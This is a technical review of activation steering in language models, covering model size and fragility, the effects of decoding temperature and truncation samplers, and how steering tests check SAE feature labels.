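*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) concludes that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. Hao and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and 70B, using difference-of-means vectors for traits such as honesty and agreeableness. As steering strength increased, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model. On multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors, steering increased the intended behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model. The paper describes the 70B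 graph as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B graph.

A difference in the vectors' relative length could produce this result on its own. If the 70B model's vectors were only a third as long relative to its activations, its graph would be stretched threefold even if both models were equally fragile. Hao and colleagues didn't adjust for this, and they leave the ratio of vector length to activation length to future work. Their MMLU exam results show the opposite pattern. With vectors built from 89 examples and a strength of 2, the 8B model scored 3.7 per cent above its baseline and the 70B model scored 8.4 per cent below.

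The relative size of a raw vector can vary unpredictably even within a model family. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found relative sizes between 0.12 and 0.27 in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no clear relation to parameter count. In Gemma 2 9B, the length of activations also varies greatly between texts. Aparin and Gaintseva found a standard deviation of 53 per cent of the mean at the last token of the prompt, compared with 8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A fixed coefficient in Gemma therefore makes a much larger relative change on some prompts than on others.

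Differences in SAEs can also complicate a comparison. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* attributes most of the difference between its Llama and Gemma steering strengths to the lengths of their decoder directions, but the paper rescales every direction to length 1, so length can't explain the difference. SAE quality matters too, because a feature that only partly matches a concept may need a larger and more damaging push to produce a visible effect. McKenzie and colleagues used SAEs trained on Gemma's base models to steer its instruction-tuned versions. For Llama 3.3 70B, they took directions from an SAE trained on layer 50 and applied them at layer 33, because this gave better results.

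Base and instruction-tuned models can also behave differently at the same size. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of the length of Llama 3.1 8B's activations during generation was 90 per cent of the mean in the base model but only 12.5 per cent in the instruction-tuned one. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would confuse this difference with an effect of size.

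Small models may also look fragile because researchers have to steer them more strongly. Wybitul and Gilligan tried to steer GPT-2 Small towards weddings, refusal and hallucination, but found these concepts too difficult for the model. Steering on gender worked better, and at moderate strengths it raised the loss on ordinary web text only modestly. If a model barely represents a concept, researchers may increase the strength until the text becomes incoherent without ever seeing the intended effect, even if the model is no more fragile than a larger one.

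### Models of the same size

Models with about 8 billion parameters also break down under steering, as Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment showed. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that generation failed completely in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at extreme positive strengths, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, stayed usable over a wider range of strengths. In Llama, 19 per cent of outputs were degenerate at a strength of 6, and the model failed completely at 20 and above. These results may reflect differences in activation length, but they don't fit a simple rule that smaller models fail first.

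Two models of the same size can also react very differently to steering. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B Instruct with Aya Expanse 8B when every layer is steered at once. Llama's text collapsed or its perplexity rose by about 4,600, while Aya barely reacted. Dividing the steering strength by the square root of the number of layers removed the damage in Llama.

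*SAIF* (2025) steers with SAE features and finds that the range of steering strengths that works for Llama 3.1 8B is only a tenth of the range for Gemma 2 models. But it measures strength in standard deviations of each feature's normal activity, which are small in Gemma, so one unit may be a much smaller change in Gemma than in Llama.

These results show that larger models can become incoherent too, but they don't rule out a general tendency for larger models to tolerate more steering. Differences between model families could be large enough to hide that tendency. For now, Vu and Nguyen's results are reasonable evidence that some 3B models are more fragile than larger models in the same families under one kind of steering. They don't show that size is the cause, and they provide little evidence about GPT-2 Small, which is much smaller and had no instruction training.

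### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study seems to have compared incoherence across different-sized models in one family using changes of the same relative size. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they measured steerability, which is how much steering changed the probability of words related to the target concept compared with words for a control concept.

One experiment on five Qwen3 models added vectors scaled to a fixed fraction of each activation's length, and used part of a set of 24 concepts to choose the best layer and strength for each model. Steering worked in all five models on the remaining concepts. The effect increased by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95 per cent interval −0.11 to 0.73), so there was no significant trend, but a moderate increase remains possible. The models were also trained separately, so they may differ in more than size.

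A study of incoherence could use the same method of setting strength, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses to compare three models. Researchers could test values of r from 0.05 to 1 in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. They would need SAEs of similar quality for each size, the same token positions and decoding settings, and random-direction controls. They could then find the r at which each model's rate of incoherent output rises 10 percentage points above its rate without steering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a similar limit, choosing the highest steering strength that keeps incoherence at or below 10 per cent.

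If small models reached this limit at a lower r, further comparisons could help find out why.

| Possible cause | Further comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More overlap | Steer features with similar overlaps in both models | The difference shrinks |
| Fewer later layers | Steer at the same number of layers from the end, instead of the same relative depth | The difference shrinks |
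| Less certain predictions | Compare tokens for which the unsteered models are equally certain | The difference in bad tokens shrinks |
| Worse recovery | Give both models the same incoherent text and let them continue without steering | The small model recovers less often |

The study would also need many more than 24 features. Uncertainty usually shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the width of Wu and colleagues' interval would take about 96 concepts. Human readers should check a sample of the outputs without knowing which model wrote them, because an automatic judge might mistake a small model's ordinary clumsy writing for damage from steering.

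## How temperature and other decoding settings change the result

Decoding settings control how the software picks a token from the logits a model has computed. They determine which changes in the logits show up in the text, though they don't affect the model's activations on a given text. Two researchers who steer the same feature at the same strength can therefore get very different text if their decoding settings differ.

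### Temperature and a shifted logit

Let y(z) be the unsteered logit of token z, δ(z) the amount by which an intervention changes it, and T the temperature. The token's probability is

p(z) = exp((y(z) + δ(z)) / T) / Σₖ exp((y(k) + δ(k)) / T).

Temperature divides both the original logit and the shift. At T = 2, a shift of 1.2 becomes 0.6, but the gap it has to close is also halved. Temperature therefore never changes which token is most likely, only how much more likely it is than the others. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit.

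Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the runner-up trails by 1.0 logit. The table gives the runner-up's probability without an intervention and with two shifts in its favour.

| Decoding | No shift | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| T = 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| T = 2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Under greedy decoding, the shift of 0.8 has no visible effect, although at T = 1 it raises the runner-up's probability from 0.27 to 0.45. The slightly larger shift of 1.2 makes the runner-up the greedy choice. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may change too. Greedy decoding can therefore hide a substantial shift or make a narrow lead look like a large effect.

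Some researchers use greedy decoding because it removes chance. *Fusion Steering* (2025) uses it throughout so that each prompt and setting gives one reproducible output, and leaves random sampling to future work. This makes it easy to attribute a change in the output to the intervention, but hard to tell how much the model's predictions changed.

### Four ways to discard unlikely tokens

Most software can also discard unlikely tokens before sampling and redistribute their probability among the rest. The table describes four common methods for doing this, called truncation samplers, and applies them to the first section's example of three tokens with logits of 5, 4 and 1. The software applies temperature before truncation.

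| Sampler | Tokens it keeps | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | The k most likely | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | The smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | 2 | 3 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | Those at least m times as likely as the top token | 2 | 3 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Those whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest | 2 | 2 |

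Top-k depends only on the order of the tokens, which temperature doesn't change. Top-nσ is also unaffected, because temperature divides the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same number. Top-p and min-p use the probabilities, which become flatter as T rises, so they let in more tokens. For min-p, the condition is equivalent to

highest logit − logit of z ≤ T ln(1/m).

With m = 0.1, min-p sampling keeps tokens whose logits are within 2.3 of the highest logit at temperature T = 1 and within 4.6 at T = 2.

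The order in which software applies temperature and truncation matters for top-p and min-p. If truncation comes first, each sampler keeps the same tokens at every temperature, and temperature only redistributes probability among them. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, point out that the widely used programs HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. The same reported settings can therefore produce different token probabilities in different programs.

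### Loops from greedy decoding, gibberish from the tail

The usual account of why generated text breaks down comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, whose 2019 paper *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* also introduced top-p. For each decoding method, they had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

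| Source of text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Top-k 40 at T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-k 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Plain sampling at T = 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Nearly three-quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop, even without any intervention. These passages were also extremely predictable to the model, with a perplexity of 1.5. People rarely choose the most predictable next word many times in a row, so a method that always does produces text unlike human writing.

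Plain sampling rarely looped, but its text was less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have too much. Drawing one of them also gives the model a strange context to continue from. Top-p sampling, which removes most of the tail, came close to human text in both repetition and predictability.

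GPT-2 Small is about a sixth the size of GPT-2 Large, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to loop less. So if the researcher used greedy decoding, a loop in its output is especially weak evidence about steering.

### Repetitive and incoherent regimes in small models

The change from loops to word salad can happen within a fairly narrow range of temperatures. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) reports an experiment with Pythia-160m, which is similar in size to GPT-2 Small. The researchers generated text at different temperatures, replaced each word with its part of speech, and measured the correlation between distant positions in the text. At T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off as the distance grew, because the text kept repeating. At T = 1.6, it faded quickly and the text was incomprehensible.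 The boundary was close to T = 1, where the text most resembled natural language.

They argue that this is a phase transition, like a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. The boundary appeared only after about a hundred training steps, so it depends on something the model learned.

Researchers still dispute whether it is a true phase transition. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, summarise earlier evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia, including a report that GPT-2's behaviour becomes nearly deterministic at a much lower temperature, around 0.1. They then tested an artificial language with a tree-like grammar, for which they could calculate every next-token probability exactly. Temperature changed the strength of long-range correlations smoothly, with no sign of separate repetitive and disordered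 phases. They acknowledge that this can't settle what happens in a trained model.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for the single prompt it tested in Pythia-70m, the model's output changed fastest at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The change at 0.5 also appeared in a crude model that picked words by their overall frequency and ignored context, so we can probably learn little about language from it.

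The temperature at which the transition occurs matters more for steering experiments than what the transition is called. Pythia-160m seems to be near the boundary between two kinds of failure at T = 1, a common default, so an intervention that makes its predictions slightly more or less certain could push it toward either one.

### Thirteen models without interventions

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, measured how much damage temperature does by itself, without steering, in thirteen instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model worked through 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. It had to write out its reasoning before answering, within 512 tokens for GSM8K and 1,024 for MMLU-Pro.

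La Rosa ran every model at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 with plain sampling, three times per question, and once with greedy decoding. Ten of the models also ran with top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ, and with top-p and min-p applied before temperature. The study includes 232,700 answers in total. The table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy under plain sampling, and the last column shows how much more often the token limit cut off an answer.

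| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.7 | Accuracy at T = 1.3 | Points lost | Rise in answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 10.0% | 38.0 | 75 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 3.3% | 36.7 | 82 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 32.7% | 28.7 | 13 points |
| Hermes 3 8B | 46.7% | 27.3% | 19.3 | 38 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.3% | 22.0% | 17.3 | 21 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0% | 27.3% | 16.7 | 29 points |
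| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 20.0% | 9.3 | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | 58.0% | 7.3 | 7 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.3% | 58.7% | 4.7 | 6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3% | 60.0% | 3.3 | 11 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.7% | 58.0% | 2.7 | 6 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 0.7 | 6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 64.7% | −0.7 | 2 points |

Six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. Size doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, kept its accuracy, while Llama 3.1 8B started at the same level and fell sharply. Mistral 7B also had a small loss, but its accuracy was already low.

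Accuracy fell almost entirely because more answers hit the length limit or contained no readable choice. The share of such answers rose by 26 to 78 points in all six sensitive models, while the share of completed wrong answers fell or stayed flat. La Rosa had another language model label 152 of the texts, with the source model and temperature hidden. It labeled all eight of the sampled Llama 3.1 texts that hit the limit at T = 1.3 as degenerate, and all eight that hit it at T = 0.7 as coherent reasoning that had been cut off. The degenerate texts that La Rosa prints begin sensibly and turn into strings of unrelated words partway through.

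When Llama 3.1 8B did finish an MMLU-Pro answer at T = 1.3, it was right 79 per cent of the time, the same rate as with greedy decoding on the same questions. This is based on only 19 answers, but it suggests that the model could still do the task until sampling picked a bad token and the text became incoherent. Hermes 3 did not show the same pattern, as its completed answers were 16 points less accurate than its greedy ones.

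Losses on GSM8K were much smaller, except for drops of 30 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 38 points in Llama 3.2 3B. GSM8K answers are about half as long, so a model has fewer chances to sample a bad token.

Truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy. At T = 1.3, all four samplers helped all four of the sensitive models La Rosa tried them on, and the best sampler for each model brought accuracy within six points of its level at T = 0.7. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over several levels of numerical precision, MMLU-Pro accuracy at T = 1.3 was 7 per cent with plain sampling, 16 with top-p, 27 with top-k, 40 with min-p and 49 with top-nσ. Applying top-p before temperature rather than after raised its accuracy from 16 to 38 per cent. La Rosa also tried the samplers on six of the less sensitive models, but none clearly helped at T = 0.7 or 1.0, presumably because those models had lost little accuracy.

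Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, also matters. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in this stage, yet Hermes lost half as much. The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether instruction training generally protects a model or which part of it does.

Each task had only 50 questions, and all 50 from MMLU-Pro were about business. But Llama 3.1 8B lost 43 points on a second set drawn from all subjects, and the two most sensitive models also collapsed when La Rosa ran them with different software, so the collapse isn't specific to one topic or program.

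A model that tolerates high temperature may not tolerate an added vector, so these results don't measure fragility under steering. But they do affect how we read steering experiments. When Louapre steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards the Eiffel Tower, only a narrow range of strengths worked, and that range may depend on temperature more than a Qwen3 model's would.

### The size of the candidate pool

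Roush and colleagues explain why some samplers protect a model better than others. They tested 29 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 122 billion parameters and recorded how many tokens each sampler kept at each step. The next table shows these counts for stories written by ten of the models, along with the share of 100 real programming problems that Qwen3.5 9B solved as a coding agent.

| Sampler | Median pool at T = 1 | Median pool at T = 2 | Problems solved at T = 1 | Problems solved at T = 2 |
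|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50 | 51 | 51 | 37% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 36% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35% | 16% |
| Top-nσ 1 | 1 | 1 | 36% | 51% |

At T = 1, the choice of sampler made no real difference. At T = 2, top-p kept most of the vocabulary, and the agent's commands became garbled within a few turns. Top-k also failed because it keeps about 50 tokens whatever the temperature, including many that don't fit when one token is far more likely than the rest.

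The researchers then tried 22 sampler settings at seven temperatures on eight models and had another language model score the quality of the text. Across the 133 combinations with recorded pool sizes, text quality tended to be lower when the pool was larger (a rank correlation of −0.77, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). No combination with a typical pool above about 100 tokens produced usable text.

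This correlation could arise because high temperature causes both large pools and bad text. To separate the two, Roush and colleagues chose the pool at T = 1 and only then applied a higher temperature within it. With min-p, quality stayed at its normal level up to T = 3, whereas applying temperature first, as is usual, had reduced it almost to the minimum score. Flattening the probabilities among sensible tokens is therefore fairly harmless, and the damage comes from letting in tokens that don't fit. Top-p improved only partly in this test because its pool at T = 1 already contains many poor tokens whenever the model is uncertain.

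Three of these researchers had helped to invent min-p, so the better results for top-nσ don't look like favouritism.

Temperature also affects model families differently. At T = 1.5, top-p sampling kept a median of one token in Gemma 4 31B, compared with 28,000 or more in three models from other families. The researchers suspect that a built-in cap on Gemma's logits keeps its predictions concentrated, but they didn't test this. If older Gemma models behave similarly, a steering experiment at a temperature above 1 would make Gemma seem more robust than Llama for reasons unrelated to the steered feature.

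### One intervention under several settings

A simplified example shows how much decoding can change the apparent effect of an intervention. Suppose one sensible token leads each of 50,000 unsuitable tokens by 15 logits, and steering cuts this lead to 13 logits. The table gives the probability of sampling an unsuitable token at a single step.

| Decoding | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
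| T = 0.7 | 0.0025% | 0.04% |
| T = 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| T = 1.3 | 33% | 69% |
| T = 1 with min-p 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 5% |

The logits are the same in every row of the steered column. At T = 0.7, about 96 per cent of steered texts would reach 100 tokens without an unsuitable one, but at T = 1 almost none would. Two researchers using these two temperatures could therefore describe their results accurately, yet one would report that the intervention is harmless and the other that it destroys the text.

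In the top-p row, the sensible token has more than 95 per cent of the probability without steering, so top-p keeps only that token. Steering lowers its share to 90 per cent, and top-p then includes about 25,000 other tokens to reach 95 per cent. Because a modest change in the logits can add so many tokens, the damage would seem to start suddenly at some steering strength, even though the logits change gradually.

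### How decoding hides damage

Greedy decoding and min-p completely hide the damage in this example. This makes them useful for getting a steered model to write well, but misleading when measuring how much the intervention disturbed its predictions.

*Steering by Influence* (2026), for example, uses strict settings to generate steered text, with top-p 0.3, top-k 50, a repetition penalty of 1.2 and a limit of 32 tokens. Whenever the most likely token has a probability of 30 per cent or more, top-p leaves it as the only candidate, so the temperature of 1.0 often has no effect. The 32-token limit also leaves little room for a loop to become obvious.

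Repetition penalties hide a different kind of damage, which is looping. A common version divides the logit of every token already in the text by a fixed number if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. With a penalty of 1.45, a logit of 10 falls to 6.9, which makes the token about 22 times less likely relative to a token the text hasn't used yet. This breaks loops, but it also makes the model less likely to repeat words it needs, such as "the".

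*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this penalty to suppress loops that steering can cause. It also screens the generated sentences for length, broken tokens and near-duplicates before human raters score them for emotional tone and coherence. This is reasonable for getting sentences whose tone people can rate. But the coherence scores cover only sentences that were generated with the penalty and passed the screening, so they don't measure how often steering made the model incoherent.

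Roush and colleagues tested how a repetition penalty affects text quality. They forced unsteered models to write 16,000 tokens, and at T = 1 almost every text produced with a strict sampler ended in a loop. A penalty called DRY, which discourages the model from continuing a sequence it has already written, reduced the share of texts that looped from 95–100 per cent to 27–38 per cent. The text that replaced the loops was more varied, but the judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

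Counting only loops would make this look like a large improvement. Automatic detectors can also miss repetition when a steered model reuses phrases with small variations. At one steering strength in Qwen3 1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's standard detector flagged none of 96 outputs, but only 12 of them were free of repeated five-word sequences and had a normal variety of words.

### When temperature does the damage

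High temperature can also make text incoherent on its own. Without any steering, Llama 3.1 8B hit the token limit on 86 per cent of La Rosa's MMLU-Pro questions at T = 1.3. A researcher who steered the model at that temperature and looked only at the steered text would see incoherent text and might conclude that the feature was essential for grammar.

Unsteered text generated with the same settings provides a baseline. In the simplified example, a third of the tokens at T = 1.3 are unsuitable even without the intervention. The measured damage still depends on temperature after this baseline is subtracted. The same intervention increases the share of unsuitable tokens by 0.04 percentage points at T = 0.7, about 9 at T = 1 and 37 at T = 1.3.

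Steering can also act like a rise in temperature. As the section on shifted activations showed, a perpendicular vector of relative size r at the final normalisation shrinks the original logits by a factor of √(1 + r²). If the vector favours no particular token, drawing at temperature T then has the same effect as drawing from the unsteered model at

T √(1 + r²).

At T = 1, an r of 0.83 raises the effective temperature to 1.3, where Llama 3.1 8B broke down. At T = 0.7, r would have to be almost 1.6. Lowering the temperature can therefore cancel this part of the damage, which may be one reason Louapre got more fluent text that way. But a lower temperature can't cancel a shift that favours the wrong tokens. If steering has made an unsuitable token the most likely one, lowering the temperature makes it even more likely and may replace incoherent text with repetition.

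Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength at which the model shows no clear degeneration, then looking for the best strength below it. Degeneration depends on the decoding settings, so that upper limit applies only to the settings used to measure it.

### Varying strength and temperature together

No published experiment seems to have measured coherence at every combination of several temperatures and a full range of steering strengths. Most studies fix the decoding settings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, for example, uses a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and a single strength for all its language-model features.

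The closest attempt is *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), which steers a model's choices between two options. The main experiment uses greedy decoding, and a follow-up repeats it at T = 0.8 without truncation, drawing five answers per prompt at seven strengths from −128 to 128. The overall pattern stays the same. That is reassuring for simple choices, but short answers give errors little chance to accumulate, and two temperatures can't show how the workable range of strengths changes with temperature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also list a repeat of their full range of strengths at T = 0.01, which is almost greedy, as a check on their main results.

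Researchers could measure part of the effect of decoding settings without generating any text. They could run the steered and unsteered models on the same fixed passages and save the logits at every position. Because temperature and truncation act only on logits, they could then use the saved logits to calculate the probability of unsuitable tokens under each setting. This would show which settings hide the shift caused by steering and which amplify it.

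Researchers would need to generate full texts to measure how odd tokens affect later predictions. A small grid could test interventions at relative sizes of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 and temperatures of 0, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, first with plain sampling and then with min-p, and with no repetition penalty. If the steered model breaks down at a relative size of 0.5 under plain sampling but not under min-p, the intervention has mainly made unlikely tokens more probable. Word salad that persists under min-p would mean that unsuitable tokens have come close to the top of the model's predictions, which is much stronger evidence that the intervention has damaged those predictions.

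## What generated text can and cannot show about a feature

Researchers usually label features automatically. A second language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that these descriptions depend only on what activates a feature, not on how it affects the output. Researchers therefore rely on steering to check them. If strengthening the "coffee" feature makes the model write about coffee, they accept the label.

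This check is an argument with three premises:

- The researcher changed this feature and nothing else.
- The text changed in the way the label predicts.
- Nothing else in the experiment explains the change.

Saying that a feature represents a concept is different from saying that it controls the concept. Ronge and colleagues start from Freiesleben's definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if changing that part changes the concept's role in the output. Steering tests only the second requirement.

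Changing one feature rarely changes only that feature. Adding a decoder direction also shifts the strengths of features that overlap with it, and some methods discard the SAE's reconstruction error. Judging whether the text changed as predicted requires a definition of the predicted change, which researchers often choose after reading the text. Ruling out other explanations is harder still, because adding a random vector of the same length, or just sampling again from the same model, might have produced similar text.

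### When the text fits the label

The best result from steering a feature is fluent text on the predicted topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found a feature at layer 18 that was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita". When they strengthened the feature with a coefficient of 2, the model wrote about drinking black coffee. General damage to the model is a poor explanation, because few disturbances would make it write fluently about coffee.

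On-topic text can fit more than one label for a feature. A feature at layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues subtracted it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" and avoided "coffin". A test that used only prompts about drinks could easily have missed this. Researchers need prompts where the competing labels predict different text.

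### Input features and output features

A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but fail to predict what steering does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular tokens. They measured both properties in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

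Both measurements use a list of 20 tokens for each feature. To make the list, Arad and colleagues use a shortcut called the logit lens, which treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation. They normalise the direction, compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

The input score is based on up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly. It is the share of those sentences in which the token with the strongest activation is on the list.

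For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large increase in the feature's strength. In each run they find the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p,

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any token near the top. In practice, the score is therefore close to the rise in probability of one token.

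Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, output scores were higher and input scores were near zero. Both scores were low in the layers in between. Few features scored high on both.

One feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 promoted the word "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The label "primary" would be accurate but would fail a steering test, while "hair" would pass even though someone labelling that feature from the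 words that activate it might never have thought of it.

Arad and colleagues then steered with the sampled features and counted how often tokens from each feature's list appeared in texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Depth explains only part of the difference, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 without being selected by score.

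This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens determine the output score and the measure of success. A feature that made the model discuss a topic using other words would do badly on both. Directions that strongly favour a single token also get high output scores, though Bhalla and colleagues suspect that such directions cause repetition.

### A disclaimer feature that reduced disclaimers

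Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was most active in statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about itself, including whether it was sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each at five strengths.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

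Disclaimers became rarer as the feature got stronger, though they should have stayed common if the feature caused them. At a strength of 500, the model often wrote about pondering the nature of thought. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of obvious repetition, so damage may account for much of the change.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner results. At a strength of −200, answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 per cent, and answers that spoke as a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent. The text was about as varied as normal. But subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so only the rise in "we" is unexpected given the label. This example therefore contradicts the label less than the Qwen one does.

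Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches and found no other coherent case. As steering strength increased, the model's text broke down before its style changed. Their study shows that a feature's label can fail to describe its effect, but not how often this happens.

A label can also name a topic when the feature responds to how the text expresses that topic. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* identified the features most specific to several kinds of text in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. When the same content appeared in another form, such as "5x3" and "Five times three", the two sets of features overlapped by only 15 per cent on average in GPT-2 Small and 18 per cent in Gemma. A feature labelled "arithmetic" might therefore respond to a particular notation rather than to arithmetic in general.

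### Strength, layer and context

In a January 2026 study, Ronge and colleagues replicated Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet work on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results, but steering was sensitive to the strength, the layer and the context.

The unsteered model's answer for its favourite sport was baseball. Steering with a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. With a feature for the health effects of coffee, the model's choice was coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and the model's grammar began to fail at 8. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon.

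In the simplified model of steering, tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths, which could explain why "soccer" came before "tennis", but not why tea came after coffee. Each example is also a single continuation with a fixed random seed, so a small change in the logits could have switched one sport for another by chance.

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late layers. But Arad and colleagues found the highest output scores in late layers. The studies may disagree because they set steering strength differently. Arad and colleagues scaled each intervention by the prompt's most active feature, while Ronge and colleagues used plain coefficients, which make a smaller relative change in late layers because Llama's activation vectors are longer there.

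Context also affected when features were active. One feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone, but active on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", even "poison". Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee", yet steering with them had different effects.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are selected and not representative. The examples show that failures are easy to find, which matters to anyone who wants to use steering as a safety measure, but they don't give a failure rate.

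### When the text does not change

A feature can affect a model's predictions even if removing it leaves the text unchanged. Removing it may shift the probabilities without changing which token the software chooses. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* found that removing features generally affected the models' confidence much more than their most likely next token.

Redundancy can also hide a feature's role. Suppose a token leads the next most likely token by 3 logits, and two features each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Removing either feature leaves the token ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 1. A researcher who removed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

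Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's recipes with placeholders instead of ingredients may be an example of redundancy. Subtracting any one of three features at a strength of 500 left recipes intact, while subtracting all three together removed much of the content. But the three directions add up to a vector 1.91 times as long as one of them, so the joint change was almost twice as large. At double the strength, one of the features alone produced the placeholder pattern in 1 of 90 outputs, compared with 7 of 72 for all three. Five other sets of three features, which made changes of the same total size, never produced it in 360 outputs, though they often damaged the text in other ways. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is only seven outputs.

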